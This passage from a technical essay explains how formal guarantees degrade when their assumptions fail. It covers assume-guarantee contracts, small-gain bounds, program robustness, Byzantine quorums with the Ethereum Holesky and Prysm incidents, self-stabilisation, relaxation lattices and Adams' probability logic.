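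The rule for combining contracts has the same gap. In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), the combined guarantee of two contracts is

(G or not A) and (G′ or not A′).

A component's proof guarantees nothing about a run in which the component's assumption fails. In a chain of fifty components, one failure at the start can make the second component's assumption false. The second may then fail to deliver what the third assumes, and so on down the chain. If the failures reach the end, all fifty proofs are still correct, but 49 of them guarantee nothing about that run.

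A margin between two contracts can stop a violation from spreading. Component 2 guarantees b ≤ 3, but component 3 assumes only b ≤ 5, so an output of 4 breaks component 2's contract without affecting the guarantee for o. If b exceeds 5, even slightly, the guarantee for o no longer holds.

### Errors along a chain

A quantitative contract can still bound the output when an assumption is violated. Suppose the proof for component 3 also showed that o exceeds a by at most half the amount by which b exceeds 5. Then the output would be at most 3 when b = 7 and at most 2.005 when b = 5.01.

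The gains from input-to-state stability give such bounds. If each gain is a single number g, an input error of size e causes an output error of at most g·e. Gains multiply along a chain, so with three components that each have a gain of 2, an error of 1 becomes at most 2, then 4, then 8. An initial error of 0.01 becomes at most 0.08, so the guarantee is graceful.

A guarantee for a whole chain of components can still be too weak to be useful, because the bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain when each component's gain is above 1. Ten components with a gain of 2 can amplify an error 1,024 times, while ten with a gain of 0.5 shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

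### Errors around a loop

In a feedback loop, an error can come back to the component where it started. Suppose component 1 feeds component 2, whose output returns to component 1's input, where an outside disturbance of size at most d also enters. Let e be the largest error at that input up to some time T. Component 1's output error is then at most g₁e, and component 2's is at most g₁g₂e. The error at the input is at most the disturbance plus what comes back:

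e ≤ d + g₁g₂e, so (1 − g₁g₂)e ≤ d.

If g₁g₂ is less than 1, dividing by 1 − g₁g₂ gives

e ≤ d/(1 − g₁g₂).

The bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time, as long as the error can't become infinite in finite time. The factor 1/(1 − g₁g₂) is the sum 1 + g₁g₂ + (g₁g₂)² + …, with one term for each trip around the loop. This result is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966.

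With gains of 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.4 and the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With gains of 0.9 and 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the inequality becomes −0.08e ≤ d, which is true for every e and so gives no bound on it.

One component may amplify errors if the other reduces them enough. Gains of 1.2 and 0.8 have a product of 0.96, which gives a factor of 25. But the gains are assumptions too, and when their product is close to 1, the bound depends heavily on them. If both gains are 2% higher than assumed, the factor rises from 25 to about 820. If they are 3% higher, there is no bound. For the loop with gains of 0.5 and 0.8, the same 3% raises the factor only from 1.67 to 1.74.

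### A product above 1

A loop whose gains multiply to more than 1 may still be stable. Suppose each component's output moves towards g times its input, at a rate equal to the remaining difference. With gains of 0.9 and 1.2, the outputs x and y follow

x′ = −x + 0.9(d ± y),
y′ = −y + 1.2x.

If the sign is plus, each component reinforces the other, and a small error doubles about every 18 units of time. If the sign is minus, component 2 counteracts component 1, and under a steady disturbance x settles at 0.43d. The gains are the same in both cases because they limit only the size of a signal, not its direction or timing. The theorem therefore has to allow for the case in which every returning error adds to the last.

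The proved gains may also be higher than the true ones. An engineer who gets a product of 1.08 therefore needs a better estimate or a different proof, such as one based on stability margins.

### Contracts with parameters

The small-gain theorem is about the size of signals, while contracts can express requirements such as "congestion always clears within ten minutes". Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017), in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, combined the two. A parametric contract is a whole family of contracts, one for each value of a parameter p:

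if the inputs satisfy A(p), then the outputs satisfy G(λ(p)).

The function λ determines how much the guarantee weakens as the assumption does. Al Khatib and Zamani (2020) explain in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts* that a fixed contract, by contrast, has to allow for the worst environment, so its guarantee is coarse even when conditions are good. They also extend the method from two components to any number.

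Kim (2019), in *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition*, applies the theorem to two adjoining stretches of freeway. In each five-minute step, some number of vehicles wants to leave the upstream stretch, and the downstream stretch has room for some number. The contracts are:

- **Upstream:** If there is room for at least 10 − s vehicles, at most 0.9s + 4 want to leave.
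- **Downstream:** If at most d vehicles want to enter, there is room for at least 10 − 0.2d.

These conditions may fail briefly. At each of the first four steps, they must hold either immediately or within the next two steps, so a jam is acceptable if it clears within ten minutes. Kim used an optimisation program to search for runs that break either contract and found none.

The two contracts depend on each other, but the road can never send more than 10 vehicles per step, so we can start from d = 10. The downstream contract then gives s = 2, and the upstream contract lowers d to 5.8. Another round gives s = 1.16 and d = 5.04. The values converge to d = 4.88 and s = 0.98 because each round multiplies their remaining distance from these limits by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

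By the same calculation, if the upstream stretch violates its contract by one vehicle, so that 0.9s + 4 becomes 0.9s + 5, the limit on d rises by 1.22 to 6.10. The increase is 1/(1 − 0.18).

Kim's theorem requires that a small change in the parameter changes the permitted behaviour only slightly. This can fail even for a smooth formula. When p = −1, the condition −(x² − 1)² ≤ p permits x = 0 as an isolated point. If p is slightly lower, x = 0 is no longer permitted, and the nearest permitted value is about 1.41 away. Kim therefore restricts the contracts to a fragment of temporal logic whose basic conditions have no such isolated points.

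### Circular promises

Without the limit of 10 vehicles, the freeway argument would have no starting point. Suppose two neighbours each promise to be quiet for as long as the other is. Both could start shouting at the same instant without either breaking their promise.

Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, close this loophole with a stronger definition of satisfying a contract. If the assumption has held up to some moment, the guarantee must hold a little longer. Each neighbour then has to stay quiet slightly longer than the other has, so they can't both start making noise at the same moment. Saoud and colleagues prove that the ordinary definition is enough for chains, but that loops in general need the stronger one.

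Their contracts also apply up to each moment rather than to the whole run. If an assumption fails at noon, everything the contract required before noon is still required.

### Choosing contracts that leave room

A designer supplied the contracts discussed so far. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, instead calculate them from the disturbances that each component can tolerate. For two components, the algorithm finds the largest disturbance under which the first still meets its specification. It then adds a requirement to the second component's specification that its effect on the first stay below that limit. Next it finds how much disturbance the second can tolerate under this stricter specification, adds a matching requirement to the first, and repeats until nothing changes.

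If the algorithm stops, the contracts are correct. For two components, the tolerances are also the largest possible, provided that each is a single limit on the disturbance's size. With three or more components, a designer has to divide each component's tolerance among its neighbours, and a poor division wastes some of it.

Monir and colleagues tried this on a small electricity grid with five units, whose voltages had to be within 45 V of 450 V after 15 steps. The calculated tolerances ranged from about 25 V for one unit to 76 V for another. An engineer can use these threshold guarantees to see which unit has the smallest tolerance.

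Capucci and Myers instead keep a running account of how much stability the connections use up. Each component has an energy-like function V that satisfies

V′ ≤ α(u) − V + λ(V),

where α(u) bounds the effect of the input u and λ(V) is the "slack". Connecting the components adds more slack. If a component uses 0.3V and the wiring 0.5V, the remaining −0.2V still pulls the system back towards its target. If the total reaches V, nothing remains, and the certificate no longer proves stability.

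### Which programs have a finite gain?

Many physical components respond smoothly to a small change in input, but a program can take a different branch. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010), in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, developed a way to check whether tiny changes to a program's input cause only tiny changes to its output. They had in mind programs such as controllers that rely on slightly inaccurate sensors.

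Continuity alone doesn't guarantee a finite gain. *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), by the same three researchers and Sara Navidpour, points out that eˣ is continuous but can amplify an error by any factor if x is large enough. A program with a gain of K must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing its input by ε changes its output by at most Kε.

Two short programs from Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, show the difference:

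- **Program A:** If x > 2, replace x by x/2. Otherwise, replace it by −5x + 11.
- **Program B:** If x > 0, replace x by x + 1. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Program A has a gain of 5. Its branches have slopes of 1/2 and −5, and both give 1 at x = 2, where the program switches between them. Program B looks gentler, because both its branches have a slope of 1. But at x = 0 one branch gives 1 and the other 0, so an error of a billionth can change the output by 1, and no finite K is large enough. (If x is an integer, the smallest possible change is 1, and program B has a gain of 2.)

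A proof therefore first shows that the program is continuous. For a branch, the two alternatives must agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. For a loop, each pass must be continuous, and if a tiny change could make the loop stop earlier or later, the extra passes must have no effect. The proof then bounds the slope along every path through the program. It multiplies the slopes of consecutive steps, just as the gains of components in a chain are multiplied. For programs with several variables, each step's slopes form a matrix, and the proof multiplies these matrices.

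Some programs are continuous as a whole even though their individual steps aren't. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths repeatedly picks the nearest unvisited place on a map. If two places are equally near, a tiny change in the distances can reverse their order and make the result after one step jump. After both steps, the result is nearly the same in either order. The analysis can handle this by treating tied steps as one group, which sometimes requires a hint from the programmer.

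The software verified the continuity of 11 of 13 standard algorithms, all but quicksort and one other, and found the best possible gain for nine. Sorting a list has a gain of 1, because changing every item by at most ε changes the value at each position in the sorted list by at most ε. For an input of size N, the best bound the software found for the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm was exponential in N³, although none of the 13 algorithms has a true gain above N.

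Whether a program has a finite gain also depends on which output matters. If every road on a map with N roads gets longer by ε, the shortest distance between two towns grows by at most Nε. But the shortest route may change to entirely different roads, so a component that needs the route can't rely on a finite gain.

A jump of limited size doesn't make a bound impossible. Program B's output error is at most its input error plus 1, and Kim's statement of the small-gain theorem allows for such constants. In a loop with a second component that has a gain of 0.5, the error at program B's input satisfies

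e ≤ d + 0.5(e + 1), so e ≤ 2d + 1.

The error stays bounded for every disturbance, but the guarantee isn't graceful, because the bound never falls below 1, however small d is.

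## What happens when more components fail than the design assumed?

A margin between contracts can absorb a small error, but not a component that stops or sends nonsense. To keep a service working through such failures, engineers run it on several computers, called replicas, and let them vote. The proof that the service works assumes that at most f of the n replicas are faulty, where f is the fault budget.

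The easiest fault to tolerate is a crash, after which a replica sends nothing. A faulty replica can also send different messages to different recipients, because of a damaged circuit, a software bug or an intruder. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault. People once generally assumed that three computers could outvote one faulty one. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved them wrong. Tolerating f Byzantine faults generally takes

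n ≥ 3f + 1

computers, so a single fault already requires four.

### Three generals and a traitor

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of these generals may be traitors. The loyal ones need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order;
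- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, Anna and Ben. The commander orders Anna to attack, and Ben tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Either Ben or the commander is a traitor, but Anna can't tell which. If Ben is the traitor, the second condition requires her to attack, so she must attack whenever she receives these two messages. By the same argument, Ben must retreat if the commander orders him to retreat and Anna reports an order to attack. A treacherous commander can therefore split the army by ordering Anna to attack and Ben to retreat, which breaks the first condition.

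Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant follows the majority of three orders: the one received from the commander and the two the other lieutenants report. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still gets the commander's true order at least two times out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same result.

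Digital signatures reduce the requirement to 2f + 1, because Ben can no longer invent an order that the commander never signed. This assumes messages arrive within a known time.

### Why two votes must overlap

Replicated services commonly use a simpler procedure, in which each working replica votes for only one value per decision. With n = 3f + 1 replicas, a value wins once a quorum of 2f + 1 replicas has voted for it. The quorum can't be larger, because f faulty replicas may stay silent, leaving only 2f + 1 votes.

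Two quorums have 4f + 2 members between them, but only 3f + 1 replicas exist. They therefore share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members. If at most f replicas are faulty, at least one shared member works correctly and has voted only once, so two different values can't both win. With f + 1 faulty replicas, every shared member may be faulty, and this argument no longer applies.

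With four replicas, the design tolerates one faulty replica, and a payment needs a quorum of three votes. Suppose replica A votes to pay a baker and replica D votes to pay a butcher with the same £100. If only B is faulty, B can vote for both payments, but C votes once, so only one payment can get three votes. If B and C are both faulty, they can both vote twice, so the baker's payment gets votes from A, B and C, and the butcher's gets votes from B, C and D. A and D then have conflicting records of who received the money, even though both are working correctly.

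This is a threshold guarantee. With 100 replicas, it holds for up to 33 faults, but 34 can leave the records in conflict, though the proof doesn't imply that they will. If 34 replicas merely crash, the remaining 66 can't form a quorum of 67, so the service stops, but it never makes two conflicting payments.

### What the count hides

More replicas make it less likely that faults exceed the budget, provided that the faults are independent. If each replica is faulty with probability 1%, the probability of at least two faults among four replicas is

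1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.00059.

Now suppose that all the replicas run the same program, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that makes them all fail together.

| Replicas | Fault budget | Budget exceeded by independent faults | Budget exceeded, including the shared bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 15.9 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.34 in 10,000 | 10.3 in 10,000 |
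| 10 | 3 | 0.02 in 10,000 | 10.0 in 10,000 |

Going from four replicas to ten cuts the risk from independent failures by a factor of about 300, but it cuts the total risk by little more than a third. Adding more replicas cannot bring the total risk below 1 in 1,000.

Running different programs on the replicas can help if no single program runs on more than f of them, because one program's failure then stays within the f failures the design tolerates. This takes at least four programs, since three would cover at most 3f of the 3f + 1 replicas.

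Designers can also replace the number f with a list of the sets of replicas that might fail together, such as all those in one building. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 then becomes the requirement that no three sets on the list together contain every replica. *Tight Bounds on Channel Reliability via Generalized Quorum Systems* (Naser-Pastoriza, Chockler and colleagues, 2025) extends such lists to the connections between computers, and characterises which patterns of failed computers and broken connections still allow agreement. The list is also an assumption, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what the replicas have in common.

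### One wrong setting on Holesky

Ethereum, a public blockchain, is a very large replicated service. Its voters, called validators, each deposit some of the network's currency, ether. The fault budget is measured in shares of this stake instead of in machines. Validators vote in epochs of 6.4 minutes, each with 32 slots for new blocks of transactions. A checkpoint in the chain of blocks is "justified" when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. If the next checkpoint is also justified, the earlier one normally becomes final.

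Each validator relies on two programs, an execution client that checks transactions and a consensus client that handles the voting. Several teams write interchangeable versions of both, so a bug in one version need not affect the whole network.

On 24 February 2025, an upgrade called Pectra went live on Holesky, a network for testing Ethereum software. *The Pectra Holesky Incident* (Seri-Levi) reports that three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had a wrong address for the deposit contract and accepted an invalid block, which two less common clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected. The three had been developed separately but failed together because of a configuration error. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) explains that developers had prepared the upgrade's configuration with the main network in mind and missed changes that the test networks needed.

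ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* recounts the incident as one consensus client team saw it. Less than an hour after the upgrade, 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid chain, just short of two-thirds. ChainSafe's validators held about 6% of the stake, and some were offline because of an unrelated bug. The team hurried to repair them to help the network reach finality. By the time it understood the problem, its validators had voted for the invalid chain, which was now justified with 71% of the stake. The Lodestar and Lighthouse teams then shut down their own validators to stop the chain from becoming final. ChainSafe thinks the earlier bug may also have helped prevent this, by keeping votes off the invalid chain.

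Ethereum's safeguards made recovery harder. Validators who sign conflicting votes lose part of their stake, a penalty called slashing, so those who had voted for the invalid chain couldn't simply switch to the correct one. Consensus clients also ignore any block that doesn't descend from the justified checkpoint. This rule is sensible as long as two-thirds of the stake is never wrong, but on Holesky it kept repaired computers from following the correct chain. Developers had to add an option to ban a block manually.

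The correct chain at one point had only 4 to 8 blocks per epoch, according to the developers' *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. Computers normally discard old data once blocks become final, but now they couldn't. Seri-Levi reports that Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 GB to more than 1 TB, and that computers on the network crashed when they ran out of memory. Exceeding the fault budget had also broken assumptions about how much memory and storage a validator needs.

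CryptoSlate's *Holesky testnet revival bolsters Ethereum's Pectra upgrade mission* reported that Holesky reached finality again on 10 March, after nearly two weeks. So many validators had to leave that removing them would take about a year, and Beiko (2025) announced a new network for testing the full life of a validator in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*.

### How close the main network has come

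The share of stake needed to cause trouble depends on what the faulty validators do.

| Behaviour of the faulty validators | Share that suffices | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| They stop voting. | more than 1/3 | No new block becomes final. |
| They vote for two conflicting chains. | 1/3 | Both chains become final. |
| They all vote for the same invalid block. | 2/3 | The invalid block becomes final. |

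The middle row holds because any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the stake must share at least one-third of it. Seri-Levi writes that reversing a final block would cost at least two-thirds of all stake, but the overlap guarantees a cost of only one-third.

On 4 December 2025, the consensus client Prysm failed on Ethereum's main network. *Mainnet postmortems*, published by Prysm's developer, Offchain Labs, traces the failure to votes from computers that had probably fallen behind the rest of the network. To check each vote, Prysm recomputed an old state of the chain, sometimes hundreds of times at once, until it ran out of resources. Over four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 slots had no block, and participation fell to 75%. Blocks still became final because participation stayed above the two-thirds that finality requires. The same bug in a client with more than a third of the network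 would have interrupted finality.

The bug had already been on test networks for a month without being triggered. Offchain Labs also reports that, as a result of the incident, Lighthouse may have been running on more than 56% of the network by 12 December, close to the two-thirds at which a bug in one client could make an invalid chain final.

A similar failure in May 2023 was worse. Participation fell to 40% one day and to 31% the next, and finality stopped for about four epochs and then for about nine. Prysm ran on only 33% of the network at the time, so it couldn't have caused the whole drop. The old but valid votes that overloaded Prysm also overloaded a second client, Teku, even though its code was different. Some of those votes came from other clients that were working as designed. Lighthouse discarded the votes and kept running. Offchain Labs considers this the better choice in hindsight,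 but notes that it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing chains.

### Late messages

A voting protocol can depend on a limit on message delay as well as a fault budget. If replicas treat any message that takes longer than a second as missing, a slow network can make working replicas look faulty and use up the budget. But Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that with no limit on delay, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one replica may crash.

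*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984; full version 1988) studies systems that are neither fully synchronous nor fully asynchronous. In one version of its model, messages may take arbitrarily long at first, but from some unknown moment on they arrive within a fixed time. The replicas use timeouts only to decide when to try again, for example with a new leader, and never as evidence for a value. Late messages can therefore delay a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones, and progress resumes after the network recovers.

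In this model, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 replicas, even with signatures. In a system of n replicas, a replica can wait for only n − f answers, because f replicas may never reply. But the missing replicas may just be slow, and f of those that did answer may be faulty. Any two groups of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f members, and this number must exceed f.

Ethereum eventually makes the opposite choice. If no block has become final for more than four epochs, the network starts to reduce the stake of absent validators, a process called an inactivity leak. Suppose validators holding 40 of every 100 units of stake disappear. The remaining 60 fall short of the two-thirds needed for finality. Once the leak has reduced the absent 40 units to 30, the other 60 make up two-thirds of the total and finality returns. The leak restored progress on Holesky, but it relies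 on absent validators being offline rather than just unreachable. If a broken network split the validators into two equal halves for long enough, each half would reduce the other's stake on its own copy of the ledger, and both would finalise their own version.

### Weaker promises beyond the budget

Some protocols keep a weaker form of consistency when more than f replicas fail. BFT2F, which Li and Mazières presented in 2007, works like an ordinary protocol with up to f faults among 3f + 1 replicas. With more than f but at most 2f faults, it no longer guarantees progress, and faulty replicas may split the users into groups that see different histories. But the faulty replicas can't invent operations that no user requested, and two users from different groups can detect the split by comparing their histories. The limit is 2f because a quorum of 2f + 1 then still contains at least one working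 replica.

In the generals' problem, designers can accept full agreement under fewer faults in exchange for partial agreement under more. In "degradable agreement", all working receivers agree if there are at most m faults. With more than m but at most u faults, they may split into two groups, one that agrees on a single value and one that uses a harmless default, which for an aircraft might be "keep the current course". This requires more than 2m + u computers. Seven computers can either reach full agreement with up to two faults, with no guarantee beyond that, or reach full agreement with one fault and partial agreement with up to four.

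### Separate budgets for silence and conflict

A single fault budget treats a replica that crashes like one that votes twice, although they do different damage. If a decision takes q votes out of n, silence can block it only if more than n − q replicas stay silent. Two conflicting decisions need at least 2q − n replicas that vote for both. With 100 replicas, the designer can choose between these budgets:

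| Votes required | Double voters tolerated | Silent replicas tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 75 | 49 | 25 |
| 80 | 59 | 20 |
| 90 | 79 | 10 |

Malkhi, Nayak and Ren used this trade-off in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019). They consider "alive but corrupt" replicas, which try to cause conflicting decisions but otherwise keep the service running. Such faults are plausible in a payment network whose operators earn fees only while it works and could steal money only by making it inconsistent. If most faults are of this kind, the protocol can tolerate faults in far more than a third of the replicas. Users can also choose different assumptions, so someone selling a house can wait for more votes than someone selling coffee.

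However, a higher threshold doesn't help when participants stop responding by accident. If Ethereum had required votes from 80% of the stake to finalize blocks, finalization would have stopped during the Prysm failure in December 2025.

### Finding the culprits

The overlap argument also shows how to identify faulty replicas after a conflict. If replicas sign their votes, anyone can check the two quorums and see that B and C each voted for both the baker's payment and the butcher's. In general, at least f + 1 replicas have signed contradictory votes. These signatures don't undo the conflict, but operators know which replicas to remove, and the owners of those replicas risk losing their deposits.

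Real protocols vote in several rounds, so a conflict may not leave such clear evidence. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng et al., 2021) shows that small implementation details can determine how many culprits can be identified, even when those details don't affect the protocol's security as long as failures stay within the assumed limit.

Signed votes prove what a validator did but not why. On Holesky, the developers planned to slash validators in controlled batches, starting with their own, although nobody had attacked the network.

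### Recovery from any state

In 1974, Dijkstra proposed a kind of system that can recover from any number of simultaneous component failures, as long as the failures are temporary. He called a system self-stabilising if it returns to correct operation from every possible state.

In one of his examples, machines in a ring pass around a token, such as permission to use a printer. With four machines, each stores a number from 0 to 3.

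- The first machine has the token if its number equals the last machine's. It passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number, with 0 following 3.
- Any other machine has the token if its number differs from its predecessor's. It passes the token on by copying that number.

In normal operation, exactly one machine has the token. If the numbers are 2, 2, 1, 1, the third machine has it. If a power surge then changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3, 1, three machines have a token at once.

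| Step | Numbers | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| After the surge | 2, 0, 3, 1 | second, third, fourth |
| The fourth machine copies 3. | 2, 0, 3, 3 | second, third |
| The third machine copies 0. | 2, 0, 0, 3 | second, fourth |
| The fourth machine copies 0. | 2, 0, 0, 0 | second |

From here on, there is always exactly one token. No machine had to detect the fault, and the system eventually recovers whatever the order of the moves.

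Until the ring has recovered, several machines may print at the same time, so self-stabilisation is better suited to sharing a printer than to controlling a railway crossing. It also requires the machines to follow their rules once the surge is over, so Dijkstra's result guarantees nothing if one machine is permanently faulty.

Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017) point out in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* that some damage makes full recovery impossible. They therefore consider programs that recover to a weaker specification when they can't recover to the original one. In *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) likewise want designers to specify what a storage system should still do after more failures than its fault model allows. Both approaches need a description of what weaker behaviour is acceptable.

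### A specification for every set of surviving assumptions

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, developed a general way to write such descriptions. The designer lists the constraints that the system normally satisfies and assigns a specification to every subset of them. If S(C) is the set of runs that the specification for the constraints C permits, then

if C is a subset of D, S(D) is a subset of S(C).

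Losing a constraint can only permit additional behaviour. Herlihy and Wing call the resulting structure a relaxation lattice. Its top is the preferred specification, which applies when every constraint holds, and its bottom specifies what the system must do when none holds.

Their example is a replicated priority queue. Suppose an ambulance service keeps its emergency calls in one, with copies on five servers. A dispatcher reads several servers, picks the most urgent call that still appears to be waiting, and records that an ambulance is on its way. Two constraints make the copies behave like a single queue:

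- **Calls are visible:** Every group of servers that a dispatcher reads overlaps every group on which someone recorded a call.
- **Dispatches are visible:** Every group that a dispatcher reads overlaps every group on which someone recorded a dispatch.

Herlihy's *Replication Methods for Abstract Data Types* (1984) had shown how to derive such overlap constraints from the data type, and that no smaller set guarantees correctness. The lattice describes what is still guaranteed when some of these constraints fail.

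| Surviving constraints | What the queue still guarantees |
|---|---|
| Both | Each ambulance goes to the most urgent waiting call, and each call gets one ambulance. |
| Calls are visible | No ambulance passes over a more urgent waiting call, but a call may get two ambulances. |
| Dispatches are visible | No call gets two ambulances, but an ambulance may pass over a more urgent call. |
| Neither | Both errors may occur, but ambulances still go only to calls that somebody made. |

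The number of copies of each record determines which error a failure causes. Suppose the service has five servers and records each call on four and each dispatch on three, and dispatchers read three. Both constraints hold, because 3 + 4 and 3 + 3 are more than 5. Then three servers crash, and dispatchers can read only the other two. Each earlier call is missing from at most one server, so at least one of the two still has it. But if an earlier dispatch was recorded on exactly the three servers that crashed, dispatchers can't see it and may send a second ambulance. If the service had recorded calls on three servers and dispatches on four, the same crash could have hidden an urgent call. Sending two ambulances is usually better than missing an urgent call, and the designer can choose in advance to risk that error instead.

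Neither of the two middle specifications is weaker than the other, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Robust LTL, with its five ordered truth values, can't express this difference, but the lattice has a separate entry for each combination of constraints that still hold.

This precision takes a lot of work. Two constraints give four specifications, but twelve give 4,096. The presentation *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems* criticises the method for this exponential growth, since someone has to specify a response for every point of the lattice, and proposes using the system's division into subsystems and components to make the task manageable. The lattice stays small if designers can describe many possible failures by their effect on a few constraints, as in the queue, where the same two constraints cover any number of servers.

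The table also doesn't limit how many calls get a second ambulance. A lattice is graceful in the sense used here only if its weaker specifications include such limits. Lynch, Blaustein and Siegel, in *Correctness Conditions for Highly Available Replicated Databases*, studied what can still be proved about a database that keeps working while its copies are out of contact. For example, suppose an airline flight has 100 seats, and a booking desk sells one only if it knows of fewer than 100 earlier bookings. If each desk always knows of all but at most k earlier bookings, each sale follows at most 99 + k others, so the airline oversells the flight by at most k seats. However, k can keep growing for as long as the desks are out of contact.

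## If each premise may be false, how doubtful is the conclusion?

A proof about a real system may rest on twenty assumptions, each probably true but none certain. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) asks the general question: if you know that an argument is valid, and you think, but aren't sure, that its premises are true, how does this limit what you should think about its conclusion?

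The philosopher Ernest Adams answered this question with a probability logic that he developed from the 1960s onwards. He defines the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false:

u(p) = 1 − P(p).

The main theorem is that in any valid argument,

u(conclusion) ≤ u(premise 1) + u(premise 2) + … + u(premise n).

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the sum counts each such case at least once. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore also at most that sum.

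The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the result in an equivalent way. An argument is valid exactly when its conclusion becomes as probable as you like once the premises are probable enough. So every valid proof degrades gracefully when measured by probability, even one like the safe-distance proof, which guarantees nothing once the front car brakes slightly too hard.

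### Twenty premises at 99%

Suppose a proof has twenty premises, each 99% certain. The theorem limits the uncertainty of the conclusion to 20%. If we also know how the failures are related, the limit may be lower.

| How the premises fail | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 20% |
| Independently | 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% |
| Always all together | 1% |

The conclusion may still be true when a premise is false, so each figure is an upper limit on its uncertainty. The uncertainty reaches 20% only if no two premises ever fail together and each failure makes the conclusion false. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that this worst case is always logically possible if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. (If the uncertainties add up to more than 1,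 the conclusion can be certainly false.)

Assuming that the premises fail independently makes little difference here, because two unlikely failures rarely coincide. A shared cause of failure makes the conclusion less doubtful, because it concentrates the failures in fewer cases. A shared cause is harmful for replicated computers, however, because the working computers can outvote one that fails but not several that fail at once.

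Many premises that are each almost certain can together imply a conclusion that is certainly false, as in the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. A lottery sells 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose is 99.9% certain, but together the 1,000 statements imply that no ticket will win. The premises' uncertainties add up to exactly 1, and the conclusion's uncertainty reaches that bound because exactly one premise is false.

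Long proofs about software have the same difficulty. The proofs about Signal's code depend on about 26,000 lines that users must take on trust. If every line matters, the theorem can limit the total doubt to 1% only if the average line has at most a 1 in 2.6 million chance of being wrong. Errors probably cluster, and a given result may not depend on every line, but showing either requires more than adding up the doubts about each line.

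### How spare premises help

The sum of the premises' uncertainties is too pessimistic if the argument can do without some of them. Suppose hikers can light a fire if they have dry wood and either working matches or a working lighter. The uncertainties are 1% for the wood, 2% for the matches, 2% for the lighter and 4% for a weather forecast that is irrelevant to the conclusion. They add up to 9%.

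Adams and Levine improve on this with the idea of an essential set, which is a set of premises without which the conclusion no longer follows. The wood is essential by itself. The matches and the lighter are essential only as a pair, because the hikers can lose either one. A premise's degree of essentialness is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set it belongs to, counting only essential sets that contain nothing superfluous. If it belongs to no such set, its degree is 0. The refined theorem weights each uncertainty by this degree:

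u(conclusion) ≤ E₁u₁ + E₂u₂ + … + Eₙuₙ.

For the fire, this gives 1% + ½ × 2% + ½ × 2% + 0 × 4% = 3%.

Ignoring a premise sometimes gives a better bound than the weighted sum. If the lighter's uncertainty rises to 6%, the weighted sum rises to 5%, but the wood and matches alone still give a bound of 3%.

If any two of three premises are enough to establish the conclusion, it can be false only when at least two premises are false. Each such case counts toward the uncertainty of at least two premises, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most half the sum of the three. If each premise is 99% likely to be true, that limit is 1.5%, compared with 2% for an argument that has only two premises and needs both. The third premise therefore improves the worst case only modestly. The actual improvement depends on how often the premises fail together.

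| How three premises at 99% fail | Limit if all three are needed | Limit if any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | 3% | 0% |
| Independently | 2.97% | 0.03% |
| Always exactly two at a time | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Always all together | 1% | 1% |

Adams and Levine apply the idea to a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong, which limits its uncertainty to 629 × 2% / 30, or 42%. If the errors are independent, its uncertainty is about 1 in 60,000.

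Almost all our confidence in the second conclusion therefore comes from independence, which is an empirical assumption. Adams and Levine call some inferences like this "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but need independence to be convincing.

### Will the proof apply, will it be right, and will anyone get hurt?

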